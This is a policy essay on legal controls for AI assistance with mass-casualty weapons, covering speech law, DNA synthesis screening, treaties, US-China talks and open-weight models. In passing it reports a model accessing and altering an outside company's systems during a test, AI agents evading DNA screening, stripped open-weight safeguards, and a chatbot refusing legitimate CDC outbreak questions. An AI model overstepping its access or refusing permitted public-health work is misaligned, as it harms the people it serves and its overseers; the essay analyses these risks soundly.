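The best current test of a content ban is a Minnesota law on sexual images. The law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids companies to let users generate realistic nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued just before it took effect. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to challenge it, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He left the First Amendment question for later. Klasfeld (2026) notes in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* that the US Justice Department supported xAI.

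On 2 October the appeals court suspended the law while it considers the case, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). A final ruling would matter for weapons rules, though the comparison has limits. A fake nude image can harm the person in it as soon as someone shares it. Weapons instructions do harm only if somebody acts on them, but the possible harm is far greater.

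In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech and that treating it otherwise would let government decide what AI may say. He is right that leaving it wholly unprotected would be dangerous, because officials could then ban chatbots that criticise them. But protection would not make weapons help legal, just as the First Amendment did not block the case against Paladin. At a panel in Congress recorded by NetCaucus (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected both full protection and no protection. Courts seem most likely to settle on a similar middle position.

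### Three ways to write a rule

A legislature could ban listed content, ban knowing assistance, or require developers to run safeguards. Each has a different weakness:

| Design | Constitutional risk | Vagueness | Harm to science | Help to attackers from the published rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban listed content | High | Low for a detailed list, high for a general one | High | High for a detailed list |
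| Ban knowing assistance | Low | Low | Low | Almost none |
| Require safeguards | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, and lower with vetted access | Low if the tests stay confidential |

A ban on listed content restricts speech because of its subject. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means the government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing mass murder is clearly a compelling interest, but narrow tailoring is harder to show. If the same paragraph remained legal in a library, a judge could ask what the ban achieved. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that government may not forbid speech just because it makes a crime more likely at some indefinite future time. This may be a problem for bans meant to prevent uplift, since uplift means roughly that kind of increase in risk.

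A ban that listed dangerous pathogens and chemicals would give attackers little new information, because such lists are already public, but it would also cover vaccine research, medicine and pollution control. Listing particular methods instead would restrict less science, but it would show attackers which methods experts consider promising. Keeping the list secret would not work in criminal law, because people must be able to find out what is forbidden.

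A law against knowingly helping an attacker is the least likely to be struck down as unconstitutional, and it hardly affects legitimate research. Congress should keep this offence for people who deliberately help attackers, and could extend section 842(p) to cover serious violent crimes under state law. Congress could also require a company to stop helping a user once a human reviewer has good evidence of the user's plan. This duty would have some effect on hosted chatbots, but none on a developer that never reads the chats or on an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer.

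A safeguards rule can be enforced without proving anyone's state of mind. The law would penalize developers who fail to test their models, filter dangerous answers and fix serious weaknesses, but it would not make each bad answer a crime. Regulators could name the broad weapons categories publicly and give developers the detailed tests in confidence, so that companies have fair notice without dangerous details being published. Anthropic has already built a classifier for nuclear questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, so this kind of cooperation is practical.

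Free-speech objections would remain. Mark and Scher expect filters for weapons instructions to count as regulation of content and face strict scrutiny, but they think such rules could survive. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. The analogy helps the government show a compelling interest, but it is imperfect because that law covered people who knew which group they were helping, while a filter also blocks people with innocent reasons for asking.

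A careful statute would therefore limit the duty to serious help with mass-casualty weapons and allow vetted access. If it required approval before release, it would also include the protections that Mark and Scher say courts expect from a licensing scheme for speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. These protections would make the scheme fairer even if courts decided that model output was not speech.

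A safeguards rule is the best of the three for developers because it addresses the danger they actually create, which is careless help to strangers. But "adequate" safeguards are hard to define, so a civil penalty is more suitable than prison, at least until a company has ignored a specific order.

### Britain's offence of possessing useful information

British law is much stricter with the person who obtains the instructions. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned an attack. The defendant can offer a reasonable excuse, such as academic research or journalism. The House of Lords also ruled in 2009 that the information must by its nature call for an explanation, which an ordinary train timetable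 would not.

A user who saved a chatbot's bomb-making instructions could therefore commit a crime in Britain without the violent purpose that section 842(p) requires. This lets police intervene earlier, but it puts curious people and researchers at risk of prosecution, and American courts would probably reject it. British law does not make it easy to hold developers liable either. Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, warned in 2024 that it was hard to identify anyone legally responsible for a chatbot's statements encouraging terrorism.

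### What a prosecutor could do with the test result

The hypothetical company does not commit any of these federal weapons offences merely by finding that its model gives novices expert-level help with a chemical attack and releasing it unchanged. Criminal law does not require the company to test the model, fix it, delay its release or report the result. Its staff know that somebody might misuse the model, but section 842(p) requires either intent to assist violence or knowledge of a particular recipient's plan.

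Officials would probably learn of the result only from an employee, or from a search warrant after they began investigating a user. A user who was planning an attack could be prosecuted before anyone was hurt. The company would risk prosecution only if someone there had known of the plan and let the help continue. Even then, the basic maximum fine of $500,000 is about two hours' revenue for a company earning $2 billion a year. Courts can impose more where a crime causes large losses, and individual employees could go to prison.

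If the company published the weights, there would be no particular recipient for it to know about, so prosecutors would have to prove that it intended the model to be used for violence. A finding about nuclear weapons would put the company at greater legal risk, because an answer could contain restricted data and the company might have "reason to believe" that a foreign state would use it. A developer that ignores its own test results on chemical or biological weapons is careless, but these criminal laws do not punish carelessness.

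## DNA synthesis screening: from voluntary checks to proposed law

Rules on physical materials apply to whoever sells them, so nobody has to prove what an AI developer knew. The most advanced proposals of this kind cover companies that make DNA and RNA to order. Many of these companies have screened orders voluntarily for about 20 years, so their record is also evidence on whether voluntary safeguards fail.

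### How suppliers check an order

Researchers order DNA by sending a supplier the genetic sequence they want, usually for ordinary work on medicines, vaccines or crops, and receive the DNA by post. The supplier can run two checks before shipping. It can use software to compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and have a specialist review any worrying match. It can also confirm who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. Both checks are necessary because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

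The DNA synthesis industry began screening before any government required it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002 and that private groups had developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily by the mid-2000s. The US health department issued screening guidance in 2010. The industry was more careful than the guidance in one respect. Members of the main industry consortium had a person review the full list of possible matches, whereas the federal method classified an order automatically from a single match, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

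### What tests of screening found

Published tests suggest that the voluntary system had serious weaknesses. In a 2024 test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material that they should have questioned. The testers were specialists, so an ordinary criminal might have had less success, but a failure rate of 95 per cent is still worrying.

A team led by Microsoft researchers tested the screening software and reported in 2025 that it did not reliably recognise some AI-designed sequences. After updates, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to be dangerous. AI has kept improving since then. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark on which every AI agent tested beat the median human expert at tasks that included evading screening.

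These results show that some suppliers do not screen, and others screen but miss dangerous orders. A law would have to solve both problems. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that participation must become mandatory and the technology must improve.

High voluntary participation would not be enough either. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds this work, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, screening would stop 72 per cent of attackers who chose a supplier at random (0.8 × 0.9), but none who knew which suppliers did not screen. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants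 to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax. A law that covered every supplier would depend less on that secrecy.

### From guidance to a condition of funding

The government first went beyond recommending screening by using its power as a funder of research. Following President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the White House published a screening framework in April 2024. Scientists with federal life-sciences grants were to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework, and the suppliers themselves attested that they did. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024), the purchasing rule was due to begin on 26 April 2025.

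Nine days after that date, President Trump signed an order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed on 3 August 2025 with no new text, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, nobody could tell which standards applied. Senator Jon Ossoff was still asking the White House for an answer in June 2026, more than 400 days after the order (Ossoff (2026)).

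The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026 and is much stronger. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also run its own surprise tests, replacing the old self-certification. Grant holders who buy from suppliers that don't meet these rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. For a large research university, these penalties would cost far more than the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53.

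The policy's main weakness is that it covers only people who take federal research money. A privately funded laboratory or a lone individual can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. The novice who most worries AI policymakers is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Insiders also matter, since the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, to a scientist from the Army's biodefence laboratory.

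*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports similar objections from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy and hoped it would push suppliers to screen every customer, but found some key terms vague. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. A later administration could also withdraw the policy, as the current one withdrew its predecessor's.

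### The June letter

Late on 3 June 2026, while the White House policy was still overdue, scientists, security experts and executives published an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. According to Quartz (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI all signed it. The congressional biotechnology commission, NSCEB (2026), counted 69 signatories. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter.

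The letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* warned of "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors. It asked that suppliers be required to screen orders and keep records of what they sold and to whom. Records help investigators after an attack and can reveal patterns that no single order would show. The letter added that buyers are less likely to misuse orders they know are traceable. It urged Congress to act that session and set one national standard.

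The letter's two requests are easy for AI executives to support because they would bind DNA manufacturers and would not require an AI company to test, change or delay a model. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, notes that two manufacturers that would bear the duty, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed too. OpenAI has separately asked Congress for mandatory rules on AI developers.

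Manufacturers that already screen orders are asking the government to make their rivals do the same, which makes commercial sense. Screening requires software and specialists, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. At about eight cents a base pair, a typical rate in the trade, a sequence of 1,000 base pairs costs $80. Half an hour of review by a specialist paid $60 an hour costs $30, more than a third of that price. Most orders do not need this review, but a supplier that never does it still has an advantage. The manufacturers' request directly supports the argument that competition weakens voluntary safeguards.

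### The bills before Congress

The letter's supporters hoped mainly for the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. Officials would keep a list of dangerous sequences, with a fast procedure for adding to it, and review the rules at least every two years.

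The bill addresses the two problems the tests exposed. Every supplier would have to screen, and auditors would place test orders at random intervals to check that the screening worked. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the fault before losing its approved status. To limit the burden on science, suppliers could offer faster review to universities with good records and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products.

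| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 | H.R. 3029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Every supplier to people in the United States | Nobody; it supports voluntary standards |
| How officials check | NIST verifies software and tests suppliers | Audits and random test orders | No compulsory checks |
| Consequence of a breach | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility | Court orders, and damages up to $500,000 for individuals or $750,000 for organisations | None |
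| Status in early December 2026 | Being phased in, with full force in October 2027 | In a Senate committee since January | Passed the House in July |

The January text of S. 3741 does not expressly require record-keeping, one of the letter's two main requests. It also leaves out foreign buyers, so an American supplier could apply weaker checks to exports. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), a review of S. 3741, points out that the bill covers the sale of synthesis machines but not what buyers later make on them. The November policy is stricter on that point.

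The only screening bill to pass either chamber creates no duties. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Better standards would help suppliers that already want to screen, but would not change how the others behave. A separate House bill on DNA synthesis security, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since its introduction on 31 August (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). NTI wants the bill's sponsors and their Senate counterparts to agree on a single text early in the next Congress, because these bills lapse in January. Congress will almost certainly miss the letter's deadline of this session.

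California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar duties within the state. A state law would help fill the gap, but a buyer could order from a supplier elsewhere unless the law covered sales into California. The case for a single national rule is therefore stronger for DNA synthesis screening than for AI frameworks, provided Congress passes one.

### Britain, Europe and foreign suppliers

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening across the EU. New Zealand has also taken steps, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026).

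Hopkins argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. S. 3741 would work this way, since it covers any company that sells into the United States, wherever it is based. Large exporters would have a strong incentive to screen, but a supplier that sells only at home or to countries with no rules would have none. An attacker in one of those countries could still plan a release anywhere.

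### Controlling biological data

Data on dangerous pathogens can give biological AI models dangerous abilities. Congress is considering three data and measurement bills that OpenAI endorsed on 15 September 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the bills would help stop AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons.

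The bills mostly aim to make biological data more useful. The U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 11 June and now in committee, would have the Energy Department create a central resource for AI-assisted biological research. The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would direct NIST to set data standards, and the SCALE Biology Act would fund a NIST programme on measurement in engineering biology. Senator Todd Young, who sponsors the first two, says the Web of Biological Data Act would also protect American data from exploitation by the Chinese Communist Party (Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act*), which is a different aim from keeping pathogen data away from a would-be attacker.

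A central gateway could still serve both purposes if it checked who was requesting access. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August report from RAND, proposes tiers of access, so that only legitimate scientists can reach the data most open to misuse (Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). She accepts that much biological data is open for good reasons, and restricting it could slow research. Another bill, from September, would strengthen the cyber defences of biotechnology companies and sensitive genomic data (Starks (2026), in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber*).

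When a developer removes an ability from a model by leaving data out of training, others can sometimes restore it, as researchers partly did with Evo 2. Access controls on the data would make this harder. They would work best for data that scientists have not yet published, because much of the rest is already in circulation. The tools are in circulation too. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.5 per cent of the biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

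### Where screening stops working

Benchtop synthesisers make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The November policy requires new machines to run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told the journal Science that many older machines remain in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines.

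Sentinel Bio, which has championed screening, also concedes that recent technical advances have made today's screening insufficient by itself, and that screening could become less robust than the organisation once hoped. It is now looking at other points of control, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens.

Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Screening also has no effect on someone who already has a pathogen. Federal law addresses that danger by requiring laboratories to register before they hold certain pathogens and toxins.

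DNA screening also does nothing to control chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives, which have their own physical controls. In the United States, explosives dealers and users of many radioactive sources need a licence. The EU restricts public sales of some chemicals used to make explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Such controls can lapse, as when Congress let the main federal programme for securing high-risk chemical facilities expire in July 2023. Many industrial chemicals also have far more buyers and everyday uses than synthetic DNA, which makes suspicious orders harder to recognise.

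### A complement to rules on models

The strongest reason to regulate materials first is that such a rule also covers people who use foreign chatbots, downloaded weights or no AI at all. There are few suppliers compared with the number of AI users, and an inspector can test a supplier by placing an order. A sales rule also raises fewer free-speech problems than a rule on a model's answers. Congress could pass S. 3741, with a duty to keep records and tighter rules for machines, without settling the disputes about how to measure uplift.

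But physical checks cannot replace rules on models, even in biology. AI can weaken screening, so model developers have to help defend it. Google DeepMind, for example, has developed an experimental watermark that would help suppliers recognise proteins designed with its tools (NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*). The watermark would not mark designs from a developer that declined to use it.

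Two imperfect barriers also stop more attacks than one. If a model's safeguards stopped half of all attackers and screening stopped 72 per cent of the rest, 14 per cent of all attackers would get past both. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because someone skilled enough to defeat one barrier is more likely to defeat the other.

None of the screening bills imposes any duty on AI developers. A company that discovered its model gave novices serious help with a pathogen could release it unchanged without warning any DNA supplier. Screening would offer even less protection in the case of the hypothetical company with the chemical-weapons finding, because its users would have no reason to order DNA.

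## Treaties, export regimes and downloadable models

A country can inspect the DNA suppliers on its own soil, but it has much less power over a foreign company that releases a model for anyone to download. International agreements might help. Four already deal with chemical or biological weapons: two treaties, a Security Council resolution and an informal group of exporting countries. All four are directed at governments, so they affect developers only through national law.

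### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 parties and no independent inspection body, as Prior notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed.

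The United Nations disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*, describes Article III as a promise not to help "anyone" acquire biological weapons. The treaty itself forbids transferring agents or weapons to any recipient, but its clause on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. A model's answer to a lone attacker is assistance, so on a literal reading Article III does not cover it. The parties have since declared at review conferences that the article covers recipients of every kind.

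Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention is more useful because it obliges each state to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development and acquisition of biological weapons within its territory or jurisdiction. A government that knew a local company was about to release a model giving serious help with a pathogen would arguably have to act, but it could choose which measures to take. Other countries could complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

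A working group has been trying since 2022 to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, including on verification, before a review conference in 2027. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), delegates made progress in August on a body to review new science, and had five negotiating days left to finish their report. They still disagreed about transfer controls: some states wanted easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful work, while others stressed their right to refuse transfers. Open-weight models raise the same dispute, because free copies help both poorly funded laboratories and attackers.

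In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. AI could help analysts search trade records and scientific papers for suspicious patterns, but inspectors would still need permission to enter laboratories and check.

### Chemical inspectors and AI companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon mainly by its purpose, so any toxic chemical, including a new one, counts unless its owner intends a permitted use. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) describes an experiment in which a drug-discovery system generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, most of them absent from government watch lists. The convention would cover those compounds as soon as somebody made them as weapons.

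The Chemical Weapons Convention's assistance clause is broader than the Biological Weapons Convention's, since states promise never to help "anyone" do what the convention bans. They must also prohibit people on their territory and their own citizens abroad from the same conduct. A government that used a model to coach an attacker would clearly break the treaty. A private developer answers only to national criminal law, which usually requires knowledge or intent, as the American chemical-weapons offence does.

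The Chemical Weapons Convention is unusual in having inspectors. Chemical plants above certain production thresholds must declare their activities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects some of them. But these powers cover only chemicals and the places that make them. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* argues that AI is moving part of the risk into algorithms and datasets, which inspectors have no right to examine.

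The OPCW convened a working group of scientists, which published *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026) in March. An OPCW presentation (2026) lists the group's questions, including what AI makes newly possible, how the organisation could use AI itself, and which signs might reveal misuse. Sofi reports the OPCW's concern that AI tools could help people find routes to harmful chemicals faster and with less expertise. The OPCW also helps member states investigate and prosecute individuals for chemical-weapons crimes (OPCW, 2026).

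Members could give the OPCW a larger role without amending the treaty. Regulators that already collect developers' chemical test results, as the EU's AI Office does, could share them with OPCW specialists in confidence. The specialists could then compare results from several companies, which no national regulator outside Europe can count on being able to do today. Companies would object that the OPCW's members include governments they do not trust with such data, so the arrangement would need a small group of cleared reviewers.

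### Resolution 1540 and the Australia Group

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member. Each country must have effective laws that stop non-state actors (people and groups acting without a government's authority) from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts and assistance, and countries must control exports of related materials, including technology.

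This resolution is the best existing legal basis for national rules on AI weapons help. A country that let its companies give everyone expert coaching on nerve agents would have trouble showing that its laws were effective. But the resolution does not define "effective". A committee reviews countries' reports and offers advice, but cannot inspect or penalise anyone. The resolution also leaves out radiological weapons, the only kind for which Amazon's researchers confirmed material uplift.

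The Australia Group is an informal arrangement in which 42 countries and the European Union agree on common lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment and control their export under their own laws. China and Russia are not members. The group also covers "intangible" transfers of technology, such as emailing a production method to a foreign customer. A chatbot's answer to a user abroad could count as such a transfer if it contained specific, unpublished information needed to produce something on the lists. The exporter would usually be the company running the model.

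The group exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, which leaves the same loophole for open publication as the American exemption. The lists also do not mention general-purpose language models. An American rule from January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of the largest closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

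| Agreement | Could a model's answer fall within it? | Who would be responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Arguably, through each state's duty to prevent acquisition | The state |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, if it assists somebody with a chemical weapon | The state for its own conduct; under national law, whoever knowingly helped |
| Resolution 1540 | Yes, through the national bans on assistance that it requires | The state for having such laws; the helper under those laws |
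| Australia Group | Yes, if it sends unpublished, listed technology abroad | The exporter, under national law |

None of the four requires anyone to test a model or hold one back.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so an agreement between the two countries would matter more than most global treaties. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington useful insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities.

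On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. He kept export controls on chips out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), which probably made it easier to accept. The presidents' Washington summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel and hold a dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

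Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange could do more to reduce weapons risks than the alert channel. If both sides measured uplift in similar ways, each could judge the other's models, and a Chinese company could not dismiss an American warning as a difference in method. The alert channel would help after something had gone wrong, and a week after Bessent's statement the public still did not know who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

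When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement extends a November 2024 understanding about decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it does not cover a civilian chatbot that helps a terrorist. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

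Rivalry could make biological weapons more attractive to states. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* argues that leaders tend to assume the worst of a rival, and that suspicion in one field spreads to others. If the United States seeks AI superiority and shuts China out of the technology, China may start to doubt American intentions on biological weapons too, and develop its own. The argument is speculative, but it is a good reason to discuss weapons testing separately from chips, on which neither side wants to compromise.

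### Proposals for wider agreements

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on prohibited uses and behaviours by the end of 2026. After Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, an agreement by then looks very unlikely. The UN General Assembly has created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can bind governments, and their mandate excludes military uses. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and has no specific rules on AI help with weapons.

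A narrower agreement would be easier to reach. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that China and the United States can cooperate where the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical". He points out that their police already work together against online scam centres and child-abuse networks. Preventing terrorists from acquiring biological weapons fits his description, since a pandemic would spread to both countries. The first agreement could commit each government to test its own companies' most capable models for CBRN uplift before release, using a shared minimum method, and to warn the other about serious findings.

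Each side could cheat on such a promise by testing badly, but the promise would still give each country an official responsible for knowing the answer. If model weights were openly released, each side could also check the other's testing.

### China's rules on generative models

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, are binding on companies that offer such services, including chatbots, to the public in mainland China. They ban output that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, and any other content that Chinese law forbids. They set no threshold for CBRN uplift, so weapons instructions fall under the general bans.

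In China, services that can influence public opinion, which in practice include the big chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a supporting technical standard, companies should test that a model refuses at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 per cent of those it should answer. American and European rules have no comparable limit on excessive refusals, though one would help biologists. But the Chinese test questions deal mostly with political and social content, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles chemistry questions.

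China's duties on companies after release are stricter than any in the United States. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If it finds someone using the service for illegal activity, it must restrict or suspend that user, keep records and report that too. A Chinese provider that discovered a user asking about poison and talking of killing their parents would probably have had to tell the authorities, whereas OpenAI did not have to. Regulators can order a company to fix or suspend its service, and other laws provide for fines and prosecution.

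The same system makes companies censor criticism of the government and report users, who get little protection from the country's courts. A democracy could adopt the duty to report credible threats of violence without the rest.

Chinese officials have also addressed weapons directly in non-binding guidance. Their AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, warns that AI could lower the expertise needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive data on them out of training. A rule with penalties would be stronger, especially for exports, because the 2023 measures cover services offered inside mainland China and don't clearly apply to a Chinese company that only posts weights for foreigners to download.

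### What inspectors could verify

Nuclear inspectors can weigh fissile material, seal it and measure its radiation. Making it takes large, specialised plants, and a country that gives some away has less left. None of this is true of software. Anyone who has a model can copy it in hours and keep the original. The file gives off no signal, and a model that teaches chemistry to students might also help an attacker. An inspector who found no dangerous model in one building would learn almost nothing about whether one existed elsewhere.

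Training is easier to see, because the most capable models still need huge amounts of computation. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a company gets 40 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. A data centre of that size draws tens of megawatts and buys its chips from very few suppliers. Countries could declare such sites and let inspectors compare the records of chips, electricity and training runs. More efficient methods will reduce the number of chips, though, and further training or simply running a finished model takes far fewer.

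Inspectors could also check whether testing happened. A developer could record a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested. This short code changes whenever the file does, so anyone could confirm at release that the published model was the one tested. Inspectors could interview the testers, repeat some tests and read the unredacted results. These checks would show whether a country enforced its own rules, which is a more realistic aim than proving that no dangerous copy exists anywhere.

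### How close open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in December 2026 they trail the best closed models by some months. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months. That figure is for general ability, and the gap may differ for help with weapons. MacCarthy describes the Chinese open models as highly capable and widely used by American start-ups.

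If open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, governments have little time to prepare. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as though it had passed CB-1, the company's threshold for help with known weapons. If open-weight models matched it three to nine months later, that ability would be available for download between September 2026 and March 2027, without Anthropic's classifiers or account checks. The gap could be longer if developers removed dangerous data from training. Still, when a closed model first shows serious uplift, officials should treat it as an early warning and use the time to strengthen defences such as DNA screening.

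Safeguards trained into an open-weight model give limited protection. MacCarthy reports that people can remove them from some models in minutes. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed for help starting a pandemic, and it answered. This shows that the model no longer refused, but not whether its advice would have worked in a laboratory.

Many specialised biological tools are already open. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 1,107 AI-enabled tools from 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools examined closely, 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source part. A tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how freely available it was, so developers were evidently not restricting the riskier tools more than the others.

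### The case for openness

Scientists outside the big companies can examine an open-weight model's internal workings, repeat one another's experiments and test its safety without the developer's permission. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which it could run on its own computers. Outsiders studying a closed model depend on the access the company grants.

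Open-weight models also benefit competition. A small company can adapt one without paying a large developer for every answer, and the developer cannot later raise the price or withdraw the model. Foreign customers have had reason to care about this since the June export order against Anthropic.

Open models can also help defenders. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Claude refused to answer some of the CDC's questions during the agency's outbreak investigation, and a model that the CDC could adjust itself might have been more useful.

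The benefits of open release are large for most models, but they are a weak argument for releasing the few that give serious help with mass-casualty weapons. Researchers can study those models under controlled access, and most businesses have no use for the dangerous abilities. A sensible rule would therefore leave the great majority of open releases unrestricted.

### Review before release

MacCarthy reports that the Trump administration's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and a group of start-ups. He finds the exemption hard to defend. Meta disclosed in August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had accessed and altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version. If the exemption held, that version would get less scrutiny than Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta can switch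 off, even though nobody could recall the weights once they were published.

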